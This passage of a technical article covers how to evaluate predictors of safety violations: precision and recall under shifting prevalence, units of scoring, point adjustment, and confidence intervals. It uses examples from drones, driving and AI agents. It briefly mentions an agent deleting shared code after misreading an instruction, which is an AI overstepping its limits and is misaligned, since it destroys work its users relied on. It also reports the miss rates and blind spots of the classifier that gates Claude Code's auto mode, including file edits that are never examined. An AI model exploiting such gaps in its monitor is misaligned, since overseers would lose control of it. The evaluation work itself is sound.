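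U-Balance, the method of Ayotunde and colleagues, changes only the training data. A window of drone flight is unsafe if the drone comes within 1.5 metres of an obstacle during it. The model's input is the same window that the label describes, so the task is closer to detection than to prediction. U-Balance first estimates how erratic the drone's movement is in each training window. It then relabels some of the most erratic safe windows as unsafe, choosing them partly at random, and trains the predictor on the new labels. The relabelling affects about 2% of the training windows and raises the unsafe share from 1.3% to 3.4%.

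The relabelled windows came within 1.9 metres of an obstacle on average, compared with 10.9 metres for the other safe windows. So the predictor in effect learns a slightly wider safety margin, which should make it catch more violations and raise more false alarms.

It did both. The table compares it with the same neural network trained on the original labels and with a random forest, which combines many decision trees. The figures for 76:1 have been converted to the training data's ratio.

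| | Recall | Precision at 13:1 | F1 at 13:1 | Precision at 76:1 | F1 at 76:1 | F3 at 76:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-Balance | 0.814 | 0.792 | 0.801 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Same network, original labels | 0.498 | 0.873 | 0.633 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Random forest | 0.510 | 0.919 | 0.656 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

U-Balance's precision of 0.792 means 0.263 false alarms per true positive. The new ratio has 76 / 13 = 5.85 times as many safe windows per violation, which raises false alarms to 1.54 per true positive. Precision therefore falls to 1 / (1 + 1.54), or 0.39.

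At 13 safe windows per violation, U-Balance's F1 is 0.17 higher than that of the network trained on the original labels. At 76 safe windows per violation, the difference is 0.01, and the random forest has a higher F1 than both. The forest and U-Balance tie at about 55. U-Balance still has a much higher F3 at 76, so an operator who considers misses much worse than false alarms would still prefer it. New thresholds could improve each predictor's scores at 76 and might change the order again.

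None of this counts against relabelling the training data. Ayotunde and colleagues left the test data unchanged, and the gain at 13:1 is real. If they had tested on equal numbers of safe and unsafe windows, the same U-Balance predictor would have had a precision of 0.98 and an F1 of 0.89. Bhat and colleagues changed both the training and test data. Repeating each collision clip about 15 times in training was a modelling choice, but balancing the test classes made their collision F1 of 0.69 higher than it would have been on the original clips.

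Making the training classes equal isn't necessarily the best choice either. Ayotunde and colleagues compared U-Balance with 14 other methods for handling the imbalance, several of which used equal numbers of safe and unsafe windows for training. None of the 14 had an F1 above 0.631 on the drone test, which is about the same as the F1 with the original labels.

Their second dataset shows how much a chronological split can affect F1 by chance. It records a four-legged robot that a person steered through a forest, and a window is unsafe if the robot is stuck during any part of it. There were 3.2 safe windows per unsafe one in training, 0.9 in validation and 6.5 in the test set, which had only 22 unsafe windows. On the test set, U-Balance had a precision of 0.408, a recall of 0.776 and an F1 of 0.522. With the same recall and false positive rate, its F1 would have been about 0.66 at the training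 ratio and 0.80 at the validation ratio. Some of the gap between the published F1 scores, 0.80 for drones and 0.52 for the robot, may therefore come from the ratio of safe to unsafe windows rather than the difficulty of forests.

### Thresholds tuned at another prevalence

The best threshold on the test is usually too low where violations are rarer. Suppose a predictor's probabilities are correct for the drone test, at 13:1, and its best F1 there is 0.80. The best threshold for F1 is then half of that, 0.40, by the rule in the third section.

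At 76:1, the same probabilities are too high. Multiplying their odds by 13 / 76 corrects them. For example, a probability of 0.40 is odds of 0.67, which become 0.114, or a probability of 0.10. An operator who keeps the old threshold therefore sends warnings for windows with only a 10% chance of being unsafe.

At 76:1, the old threshold gives an F1 of 0.53, so the best F1 is at least that high, and the new threshold on the corrected probability should be at least 0.27. That is about 0.68 on the predictor's original scale.

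A threshold based on harm, such as the 0.048 in the third section, applies to the true probability at any prevalence, so the equivalent threshold on the uncorrected probability changes with prevalence. At 76:1, a window with a true probability of 0.048 has an uncorrected probability of about 0.23. U-Balance's training labels contain extra unsafe windows, which probably inflate its probabilities even at the original ratio, so a developer should check those probabilities against unaltered data before applying a threshold like this.

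Prevalence can also change after deployment. Siblini and colleagues suggest tracking F1 at a fixed reference prevalence alongside the ordinary F1. If only the ordinary score falls, violations have probably become rarer, and a new threshold may be enough. If both fall, the predictor has become worse at telling violations from safe cases and may need retraining.

### How rare are violations in use?

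AI developers have published few figures on how often agents break safety rules in normal use. They have published more about harmful or worrying conversations, which gives a rough idea of the scale.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a potential for severe disempowerment in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 of them, depending on the topic. Severe disempowerment means that the AI's influence had fundamentally compromised the user's judgment. The abstract of the research paper, *Who's in Charge?*, adds that rates were substantially higher for personal matters such as relationships.

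Estimates this small are hard to verify. A classifier that wrongly flagged one message in 10,000 would produce an estimate of 0.01% even if there were no real cases. OpenAI acknowledges that such rare conversations are difficult to detect and measure.

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its own coding agents over five months, according to the technology news site SecurityBrief. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none triggered the highest level. That is less than one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. However, an alert isn't a confirmed violation, and the count leaves out any violations the monitor missed.

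Anthropic has published error rates for a comparable system. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier, instead of the user, approves or blocks risky actions before they run. Anthropic's examples of actions the classifier should block include an agent deleting shared copies of code after misreading an instruction. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, Anthropic reports a false positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. The first figure is based on 10,000 real requests and the second on only 52 real harmful actions, according to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Neither figure measures how common harmful actions are.

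The table shows the precision these systems would have at three low prevalences if their test rates stayed the same. What counts as a case differs between systems (a whole run, a short window or a single action), so the table is not a ranking.

| Prevalence | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SafetyDrift* | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
| Gemma3-27B on *PreAct-Bench* | 0.059 | 0.006 | 0.0006 |
| U-Balance, drones | 0.33 | 0.047 | 0.005 |
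| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.02 |

If one run in 1,000 involves a violation, *SafetyDrift* would give about 125 warnings for each correct one. Auto mode would give about six at the same prevalence, mainly because its false positive rate is much lower.

### When the cases themselves are different

A test designer who adds violations often picks harder safe cases too, which makes the false positive rate in the test differ from the rate in deployment.

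*Measuring the Permission Gate* shows how large the effect can be. It tested Claude Code on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, such as which of several code branches to delete. According to besthub.dev, auto mode blocked 27 of 142 unauthorised actions and 22 of 111 permitted ones. The miss rate was therefore 81%, and the false positive rate was 19.8%, about 50 times the figure for real traffic. Some of the misses were file edits, which the classifier never examines. On these tasks, a blocked action was no more likely to be unauthorised than one that went through. A conversion that used the rates from these tasks would therefore be badly wrong for real traffic, and vice versa.

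Smaller differences within one test matter too. Working back from the *PreAct-Bench* results, GPT-5-mini flagged about 0.5% of the harmless academic runs but 5.5% of the harmless political ones. Its precision at 8% prevalence is 0.93 for the first and 0.54 for the second, although its recall is nearly the same. (GPT-5-mini also wrote the runs, so its scores may be flattering in general.)

When a test contains several kinds of safe case, it is better to convert precision using a separate false positive rate for each kind. If the dashcam model of Bhat and colleagues has a precision and a recall of 0.69 for collisions, which fits its F1, it would raise about 20 false alarms on the 132 test clips without a collision. Applying a single false positive rate to the original clips, which have 52 others per collision, gives a precision of 0.08. But those 52 are 9 near-collisions and 43 clips of normal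 driving, whereas the test has equal numbers of each. Precision would be about 0.20 if all the false alarms came from near-collisions, and about 0.05 if they all came from normal driving. The true figure should be nearer 0.20, because the model probably mistakes near-collisions for collisions more often than it does normal driving.

The drone figures may be too pessimistic for the same reason. Software placed the obstacles to make flights difficult, whereas a drone over open fields would spend most of its time far from anything it could hit. The false positive rate, 1.6% among these obstacles, could be much lower there. Recall could also change, in either direction, if the violations that occur in use differ in kind from those in the test.

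An operator can avoid much of this guesswork by running the predictor during ordinary operation without acting on its warnings. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safety filter for AI agents, points out that the share of actions a filter blocks is not an estimate of its false positive rate, which requires labelled cases. The share does set an approximate upper limit, because false alarms can't outnumber warnings. If a predictor warns in 0.3% of ordinary cases and violations are rare, its false positive rate can't be much above 0.3%. Labelling only the warnings then gives the precision at the real prevalence and on the real mix of cases. Staff would still need another way to find the violations the predictor missed.

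## What counts as one prediction, and how are scores combined?

Before calculating precision or recall, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one case. It could be one second of taxiing, a ten-second window, a single violation or a whole run. In the example below, this choice alone changes F3 from 0.35 to 0.95.

### One set of warnings, four scores

Suppose a predictor monitors four taxiing runs of 60 seconds each. Every second it either issues a warning or does not, and a warning predicts a violation within the next five seconds. The violations are momentary.

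| Run | Violations at second | Warnings at second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50 | 16, 17, 18, 19 |
| B | 40 | 9, 10, 11, 39 |
| C | none | 25 |
| D | none | none |

If each second is a case, a warning is right when a violation follows within five seconds. The five seconds before each of the three violations are positive cases, which makes 15 in total. The predictor warned in 5 of these and in 4 other seconds.

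If each ten-second window (seconds 1–10, 11–20 and so on) is a case, three windows contain a violation, and the predictor warned in two of them. It also warned in three windows without a violation. The burst of warnings in seconds 9 to 11 of run B spans two windows, so it counts as two false alarms.

Event-based scoring treats each violation as one event and each unbroken series of warnings as one alarm. An alarm came shortly before two of the three violations, and two of the four alarms were correct.

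If each run is a case, the predictor has no misses and one false alarm, run C. The second violation in run A came without a warning, but the run already counts as a success. Run B would count as a success even without the warning at second 39, because of a false alarm half a minute earlier.

| Unit | Prevalence | Precision | Recall | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 6.3% | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
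| Ten-second window | 12.5% | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Event | none | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Run | 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

Event-based scoring has no count of non-violations, and therefore no true negatives. Prevalence and the false positive rate are then undefined, so the conversion in the previous section doesn't work.

The best unit to count as one prediction is usually the one that people act on. A pilot responds to an alarm, which may last several seconds, so it makes sense to count events when scoring a taxiing monitor. If a monitor shuts down an AI agent at the first warning, nothing after that warning matters, so it makes more sense to count whole runs.

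### Prevalence depends on the horizon

A longer forecast horizon makes more moments count as positive. If violations are brief and far apart, the share of moments with a violation in the next h seconds (the prevalence) is roughly h times the number of violations per second. Moving from a 3-second to a 12-second forecast therefore increases the prevalence about fourfold.

*BATON* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides data on a similar problem, predicting when drivers will take back control from driving assistance. The benchmark contains 1,793 takeovers in 162 hours of everyday driving. Assistance was on for about half of that time, so there were roughly 23 takeovers per hour of assisted driving. If an evaluator scored every moment of assisted driving, prevalence would be 0.6% with a one-second horizon and 3.1% with a five-second horizon. The F1 of a predictor that always warns would rise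 from 0.01 to 0.06. The benchmark scores selected windows instead, so its own prevalence is different.

Window length also changes the share of positive cases. If each second has an independent 0.1% chance of a violation, 5.8% of one-minute windows contain at least one, and so do 97% of one-hour runs. Real violations tend to cluster, which makes these shares smaller, but nearly every case can still be positive when each run is scored as one prediction.

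### Warnings that come too late

In run B, the correct warning came one second before the violation. Sharifi and colleagues took three seconds as the minimum a human needs to take over, so by that standard the warning came too late. The violation then counts as a miss, and event-based recall falls from 0.67 to 0.33. Precision is 0.25 if the late warning counts as a false alarm and 0.33 if the evaluator leaves it out. Leaving it out seems fairer, since a crew that hears an alarm and then sees a violation won't think the alarm was false.

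A fixed minimum is crude because the time needed to avoid a collision depends on the situation. In *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data*, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculate a deadline for each crash, which is the first moment when no combination of steering, braking and acceleration would have kept the car clear of the other vehicles. They find it by replaying the other vehicles' recorded movements and searching for an escape at each moment.

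They used this method to test three warning formulas on 5,050 simulated highway trips, 50 of which ended in a crash. Recall generally fell when they required the warning to come half a second or a full second before the deadline. The method assumes that the other drivers would have moved the same way whatever the car did, which is reasonable only over a short time.

When lead times are short, a model can also end up detecting a takeover that has already begun instead of predicting one. Wang and colleagues score takeover predictions in two ways. The first gives the model data that includes the driver's inputs as the takeover begins. The second removes every signal of the driver's intervention and cuts off the data before the intervention starts. The models that scored highest on the first task scored close to the base rate on the second, so most of their apparent predictive skill came from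 detecting that the driver was already acting.

### Merging repeated warnings

Most monitors repeat a warning for as long as the danger lasts, so event-based scoring has to merge repeated warnings into single alarms. An evaluator may also merge warnings separated by a short gap, so that a flickering warning counts as one alarm. Merging can raise or lower precision. In the example, it turns five correct and four wrong warnings into two correct and two wrong alarms, and precision falls from 0.56 to 0.50.

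Merging also lets a monitor score well by warning continuously. Such a monitor would raise only four alarms, one per run. Two of them would count as correct, and all three violations would have a warning. Its F1 would be 0.67 and its F3 0.91, both higher than the actual predictor's.

One remedy is the composite F-score, which combines recall per event with precision per time step. *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), a survey of measures for anomaly detection, recommends it when one warning per event is enough. The composite F1 is 0.61 for the predictor in the example and 0.12 for the constant alarm.

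Tatbul, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Precision and Recall for Time Series*, offer a more flexible solution called range-based precision and recall. They designed it for anomalies that last for some time, but it also works for the five-second stretch before each violation. The recall for one stretch is

α × existence + (1 − α) × overlap.

Existence is 1 if at least one warning falls in the stretch and 0 otherwise. Overlap is the share of the stretch that the warnings cover, and the evaluator can reduce it if the warnings are split into several fragments. The evaluator chooses α, between 0 and 1, and averages the result over all stretches.

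In the example, the warnings cover 4/5 of the first stretch, none of the second and 1/5 of the third. With α = 0, recall is 0.33, the same as the per-second score. With α = 1 it is 0.67, the same as the event-based score, and with α = 0.5 it is 0.50.

The evaluator can also give more weight to early seconds. If the five seconds have weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, recall with α = 0 falls to 0.24, because both series of warnings missed the first second. Tatbul and colleagues suggest weighting the early part more when a fast response is critical, and the late part more when the response is irreversible, such as firing a missile. For hard braking, they suggest weighting the middle more, since braking too early startles passengers and braking too late may cause a collision.

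Range-based precision is the average share of each alarm that falls inside a true stretch. It gives no reward for existence, so a constant alarm gains little. In run A, only about a sixth of that alarm's time would be inside a true stretch. But a one-second alarm scores the same as a four-second one if both fall entirely inside a true stretch.

### Why point adjustment inflates F1

Anomaly detection researchers long relied on a shortcut called point adjustment. If a detector flags any time step in an anomaly, the evaluator counts every step of that anomaly as detected, then calculates precision, recall and F1 from the step counts. Researchers usually justify this by saying that one alert during an anomaly may be enough for someone to react.

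That argument is fair for recall, but point adjustment also distorts precision. One lucky flag in a 100-step anomaly counts as 100 true positives, while a false alarm counts as one false positive.

Suppose a recording has 10,000 steps, including ten anomalies of 100 steps each, and a program flags 3% of all steps at random. Each anomaly has a 95% chance of containing at least one flag, because 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.95. After adjustment, the program averages about 952 true positives, 48 misses and 270 false alarms, which gives an F1 of 0.86. Without adjustment, it averages 30 true positives, which gives an F1 of 0.05.

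This also happens on real benchmarks. Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection*, found that random scores reached an F1 of 0.97 with adjustment and 0.22 without it on recordings from a water treatment plant. Random scores beat the published methods on four of five datasets. The effect is also large for real detectors. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) gives an example in which adjustment raises the F1 of one set of predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

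A developer of a violation predictor could make the same mistake by counting all five seconds before a violation as correctly predicted when the predictor gave a warning in only one of them. In the taxiing example, this would raise the per-second F1 from 0.42 to 0.69.

Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, PA%K, which adjusts an anomaly only if the detector flags at least K% of it. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested this and other replacements with random scores on 250 recordings. A single random attempt rarely came close to real detectors under any of the replacements. But under some of them, the best of several attempts came close on many recordings, and a developer might make the same selection by trying several random seeds and reporting one. With affiliation F1, which rewards flags for being close in time to an anomaly, the best of three random attempts reached 90%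 of the best real detector's score on a quarter of the recordings. With range-based F1, the best of 41 attempts did so on only 6%.

### Predicting when a self-driving car will leave the road

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared four ways of predicting failures of a simulated self-driving car. The test contained 265 failures, some from driving in moderate or severe bad weather and others from versions of the driving network the researchers had deliberately made faulty.

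Two of the methods warn when the driving network is uncertain. Deep Ensembles trains several copies of the network from different random starting points and measures how much their outputs differ. MC-Dropout runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. SelfOracle warns when a second network reconstructs the camera image poorly, which suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. ThirdEye uses maps of which parts of the image most influence the driving network.

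For each failure, the researchers checked for a warning in windows one, two and three seconds before it. They counted false alarms on separate drives in normal sunny conditions, and combined precision and recall with β = 3 because missing a failure is so serious. The table gives averages over the three lead times and three groups of failures, except for the F1 column, which is calculated here from the average precision and recall.

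| | Precision | Recall | F3 | F1 | F3 at 1 s | F3 at 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Ensembles (50 networks) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| MC-Dropout (32 samples) | 0.37 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| SelfOracle | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| ThirdEye | 0.24 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

Deep Ensembles is clearly best on all of these scores. A version with five networks, which needs less compute, still had an F3 of 0.90, though its precision was only 0.78.

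MC-Dropout and SelfOracle nearly tie on F3, but SelfOracle scores much higher on F1. MC-Dropout catches more failures, but nearly two thirds of its warnings are false. The tie also disappears at specific lead times, with SelfOracle better one second before a failure and MC-Dropout better three seconds before. Grewal and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that three seconds is enough to avoid a failure at the car's speed of 30 mph. A developer who needs that much time should use the three-second results to choose between the two.

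The type of failure matters even more. In severe weather, SelfOracle's F3 was 0.92 and MC-Dropout's was 0.71. With faulty driving networks, SelfOracle's was 0.57 and MC-Dropout's was 0.90. This makes sense because a faulty network can fail on a sunny road that closely resembles SelfOracle's training images.

The precision figures depend on how much normal driving the researchers included, since more sunny laps would have added false alarms while the number of failures stayed at 265. Warnings on safe stretches of snowy road don't seem to count, though false alarms are probably more likely there. The paper isn't entirely clear about this, since another passage describes precision as measured in anomalous conditions.

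Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, later used Deep Ensembles as a baseline for a different task, predicting whether a car's planned path will cause a collision. Their monitor, RiskMonitor, learns directly from plans that led to collisions. On recordings of real driving, its better version was significantly better than Deep Ensembles at ranking risky plans above safe ones, for all four planning systems in the study. At a threshold that caught half of the collisions, its precision was between 0.47 and 0.63. In a simulator where half the samples were positive, its precision at the same recall was 0.95, though the higher prevalence explains at least part of the difference.

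### Averages and pooled counts

MC-Dropout's F3 of 0.76 is an average of separate F3 scores. Computing F3 from its average precision and recall gives 0.80. The same calculation raises SelfOracle's F3 from 0.75 to 0.77, so MC-Dropout's lead grows from 0.01 to about 0.03.

*Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies* (Forman and Scholz, 2010) shows how large such differences can be. In cross-validation, a developer splits the data into parts, called folds, and tests on each fold after training on the others. The paper's example is a text classifier tested on four folds, with 15 positive documents among about 1,500.

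| Fold | True positives | False alarms | Misses | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The average of the four F1 scores is 0.69. The F1 of the average precision and average recall is 0.73. Adding up the counts first gives 14 true positives, 19 false alarms and 1 miss, for an F1 of 0.58. Forman and Scholz recommend adding up the counts first, because the other two methods are biased when positives are rare.

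The pooled score is lowest here because most of the false alarms are in one fold. Pooling counts all 13 of that fold's false alarms, whereas averaging limits how much a single bad fold can lower the score.

Rare violations cause a further problem because some runs or folds contain none. F-beta is then zero if the predictor raises a false alarm and undefined if it raises no alarm. In the taxiing example, the event-based F1 is 0.67 for runs A and B, 0 for run C and undefined for run D. The average over runs is 0.33 if the software scores run D as 0, 0.44 if it skips run D, and 0.58 if it scores run D as 1 because the predictor correctly raised no alarm. The pooled F1 is 0.57 however the software handles run D.

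Skipping undefined folds can also hide failures. In a second example from Forman and Scholz, the classifier flagged nothing in one fold, so it missed all four positives in that fold. Skipping the fold raises the average F1 from 0.67 to 0.89.

Averaging scores across scenarios is still reasonable when each scenario should count equally. A reader would learn almost nothing about performance in fog from a score that pools a thousand sunny runs with ten foggy ones. Even then, a separate score for each scenario is more useful than the average, as the SelfOracle results show.

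### Class-weighted F-scores

A class-weighted F-score is the average of two F-beta scores, one with violations as the positive class and one with safe cases as the positive class, weighted by the number of cases in each class. When violations are rare, almost all the weight goes to the safe class.

At 1% prevalence, a program that never warns has an F2 of 0 on violations. On safe cases, its precision is 0.99 and its recall is 1, so its F2 is 0.998. The weighted average is 0.99 × 0.998 + 0.01 × 0, or about 0.99.

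*Learning from Change* (Kapel, Lennartz et al., 2026) used this score to evaluate models that predict which changes to IT systems at the bank ING will cause serious incidents. About 2.4% of the changes caused one. The models had weighted F2 scores between 0.88 and 0.93, but their precision was only 0.02 to 0.05. At that prevalence, a model that never warned would score 0.97. The study also weights severe incidents more heavily in its evaluation. If the F2 score includes that weighting, a model that never warned would still score between 0.87 and 0.92.

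The study's "weighted recall" averages the recall of the two classes in proportion to their size, which makes it the same as accuracy, as defined in the second section. LightGBM, one of the best models, had a weighted recall of 0.91, which means it classified 91% of the changes correctly, not necessarily that it caught 91% of the changes that caused incidents.

The model probably caught very few incidents. If 24 of every 1,000 changes cause an incident, an accuracy of 0.91 and a precision of 0.02 imply that the model flagged about 68 changes and was right about one or two of them. Its recall was therefore about 6%, no better than flagging 68 changes at random. The exact figure depends on rounding and on whether the score includes the severity weights.

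Kapel and colleagues chose each model's threshold to maximise weighted F2, which favours giving few warnings. Two of the models had thresholds of 98 and 99 on a scale of 0 to 100. They suggest that these thresholds probably serve to maximise recall, but raising a threshold reduces the number of warnings, so it cannot increase recall.

The existing rule-based system has a weighted recall of 0.56 and a weighted F2 of 0.88 in the same table. These figures don't fit the paper's formulas, which would give a weighted F2 of about 0.6 at that recall. The comparison with the old system is therefore unreliable.

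### False alarms per hour

An operator can't tell from a false positive rate how often the alarm will sound without knowing how many cases the predictor scores per hour. When violations are rare,

false alarms per hour ≈ false positive rate × cases per hour.

*Network Anomaly Detection in Cars* (Meyer, Häckel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a system that checks messages on a car's internal network. A message sent every 100 milliseconds is sent 36,000 times an hour. A false positive rate of 0.001% therefore produces 0.36 false alarms an hour, or one every 2.8 hours of driving. A car with 50 such messages would have 18 false alarms an hour.

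The predictor in the second section, with a false positive rate of 2%, would raise 72 false alarms an hour if it scored one window per second. To stay below one an hour, its false positive rate would have to be under 0.03%. As with the taxiing monitor, a crew would hear several of these false alarms as one. Xiong and colleagues, whose windows overlap, therefore merge false alarms into events and count the events per minute.

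Predictors that score different units can also be compared under the same limit on false alarms per hour. At one false alarm per hour, the best model in the takeover benchmark of Wang and colleagues catches 28% of takeovers. Measuring such a low rate takes many hours of recordings, and Xiong and colleagues had only about 50 minutes of driving.

### Warnings that prevent the violation

A warning that makes a pilot brake in time looks like a false alarm in the log, so the logs become misleading once people act on warnings.

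The taxiing example in the first section had 40 correct warnings, 60 false alarms and 10 misses. Suppose the crew acts on the warnings and prevents 35 of the 40 violations. The log then shows 5 correct warnings, 95 apparent false alarms and the same 10 misses. Because the prevented violations are logged as false alarms, the crew's response lowers measured precision from 0.40 to 0.05 and recall from 0.80 to 0.33, although the predictor is the same and the airport is much safer.

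This may also have affected the comparison at ING. Staff were already using the rule-based risk score to decide whether a change was ready to deploy. If they fixed or cancelled some of the changes it flagged, those changes caused no incident and counted as false alarms for the rule-based score. The new models were tested on past data, so nobody had acted on their warnings.

Replaying recorded data can settle some of these cases. Yan and colleagues' method could show whether a car could still have avoided a crash if the driver had braked a second later. Their own evaluation doesn't check this on trips without a crash, and instead counts every warning on them as a false alarm. This includes warnings before a near miss, because they found no objective definition of a near miss.

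In a simulator, a developer can run the same scenario with and without the response. Xiong and colleagues did this with a simple rule that brakes the car to a standstill when RiskMonitor predicts a high risk. In a set of deliberately dangerous scenarios, the collision rate was 63.9% without the rule and 23.7% with it. So braking prevented a collision in at least 40 of every 100 runs, and a developer who looked only at the braking runs would have counted those warnings as false alarms. To label a particular warning, the developer can rerun its scenario with braking switched off and see whether the car crashes. If the simulator or the driving system behaves randomly, the developer needs several reruns to estimate how likely the crash was.

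## How far can a score be trusted when the test holds few violations?

A test with 10,000 windows may contain only 20 violations. A predictor that catches 18 of them has a recall of 0.90, but on another 20 violations from the same system it might catch 15 or all 20. The 9,980 safe windows don't reduce this uncertainty, because recall is calculated only from the violations.

### Intervals for recall and precision

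A 95% confidence interval turns the uncertainty into a range. If someone repeated the test many times and calculated the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. For a predictor that catches k of n violations, the Wilson interval for recall is

(k + z²/2 ± z × √(k(n − k)/n + z²/4)) / (n + z²), with z = 1.96.

If a predictor catches 18 of 20 violations, the 95% Wilson interval for its recall is (19.92 ± 3.26) / 23.84, or 0.70 to 0.97, so it may miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of violations. *SafetyDrift* catches 36 of 38 violating runs, which gives an interval of 0.83 to 0.99. U-Balance catches roughly 17 of 22 unsafe robot windows, which gives 0.57 to 0.90.

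The Wald interval, a simpler textbook method, gives 0.90 ± 0.13 for 18 of 20, and its upper limit of 1.03 is impossible. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated tests with 20 positive cases and a true recall of 0.95. The Wald interval contained the true value only 66% of the time.

When a predictor catches every violation in the test, the rule of three gives an upper limit on its miss rate. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses among n violations is (1 − m)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−mn</sup>. That chance falls to 5% when mn is about 3, so the largest plausible miss rate is about 3/n. With 20 violations and no misses, the miss rate could still be about 15%. To show a miss rate below 1%, a developer needs about 300 violations with no misses.

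For precision, n is the number of warnings. In the taxiing example from the first section, 40 of the 100 warnings were right, and the predictor caught 40 of the 50 violations. Its precision of 0.40 has an interval of 0.31 to 0.50, and its recall of 0.80 has an interval of 0.67 to 0.89. A stricter threshold usually raises precision but leaves fewer warnings to estimate it from, which makes the estimate less certain. If only 10 warnings remain and 9 are right, the interval runs from 0.60 to 0.98.

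One evaluation can therefore measure one kind of error well and the other badly. For Claude Code's auto mode, the interval for the false positive rate, based on 10,000 requests, is about 0.3% to 0.5%. The interval for the miss rate, based on 52 harmful actions, is about 9% to 30%.

### Intervals for F-beta

F-beta combines three counts, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to it directly. The bootstrap can provide an interval instead, by imitating a repeated test. For the taxiing example, the evaluator draws 1,000 windows at random from the 1,000 in the test, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some windows appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator calculates F3 from the drawn windows, repeats this a few thousand times, and discards the lowest and highest 2.5% of the results. The range of the remaining results is the 95% interval, roughly 0.62 to 0.81 for the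 measured F3 of 0.73.

The basic bootstrap fails when the counts are very small. If the predictor caught all 20 violations, it catches every violation in every redrawn test, so the bootstrap interval for recall is 1 to 1. To fix this, Anglin adds one imaginary case to each of the four boxes (true positives, false alarms, misses and correct silences) before drawing. In simulations with 10% prevalence, this brought the intervals for F1 close to 95% reliability, while the basic bootstrap often fell short even with 100 to 300 cases. For tests of 100 cases or fewer, *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score* (2023) recommends two methods based on the Wilson interval.

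Goutte and Gaussier (2005), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Precision, Recall and F-Score, with Implication for Evaluation*, use a Bayesian approach that gives each score a probability distribution instead of a single value. A simple program can do this for any β by repeatedly drawing three random numbers from gamma distributions with shapes TP + ½, FN + ½ and FP + ½, and putting them into the F-beta formula in place of the counts. The added halves are a common choice of prior, the assumption made before seeing any data. For the taxiing example, the middle 95% of the results is again about 0.62 to 0.81.

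There are also formulas for the job, and *Statistical Formulas for F Measures* (2020) derives a standard error for F-beta with any β. On the log-odds scale, which keeps the limits between 0 and 1, the large-sample standard error is

SE of ln(F / (1 − F)) ≈ √(1/TP + (β⁴ × FN + FP) / (β² × FN + FP)²).

For the taxiing example with β = 3, this standard error is √(1/40 + 870/150²) ≈ 0.25. The log-odds of F3 are 0.98, so going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives an approximate 95% interval for F3 of 0.62 to 0.81. The 60 false alarms contribute about 4% of the variance of F3, and the 50 violations contribute the rest. Under F1, the false alarms contribute about 31%. A developer who chooses a high β because misses matter most therefore gets a score that depends more on the few violations in the test.

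An interval for the difference in F-beta is a better way to compare two predictors on the same test than checking whether their separate intervals overlap. To find it, the evaluator can repeatedly resample the test windows, using the same sample for both predictors, and calculate the difference each time. Suppose one predictor catches 18 of 20 violations and the other catches 15 of those same 18 and no others. They differ on only three violations, and if they were equally good, one of them would catch all three a quarter of the time.

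### Windows from the same run

All of these intervals assume independent cases, and neighbouring windows aren't independent. A predictor that recognises a slow drift out of the lane will probably catch every violating window in it, so five such windows provide less evidence than five separate drifts.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

1 + ρ(B − 1),

where B is the average number of windows per run and ρ describes how similar the predictor's results are within a run. It is 0 if the windows are independent and 1 if the predictor always catches or misses all of a run's windows together. Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 50 violating windows in the taxiing example came from ten runs with five windows each, and ρ was 0.5, the design effect would be 3 and the 50 windows would be worth about 17. The interval for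 recall would widen from 0.67–0.89 to 0.56–0.93.

Anglin simulated this problem with texts grouped by writer. Texts by the same writer resemble one another, as do windows from the same run. With 5 to 50 writers, about 30 texts each and a ρ of only about 0.11, a standard interval that ignored the grouping contained the true value about 65% of the time. With 400 texts in total, a score of 0.90 and a ρ of 0.1, the margin of error was 0.043 with 10 texts per writer and 0.093 with 50. A developer who can label only a limited number of windows should therefore take a few from each of many runs.

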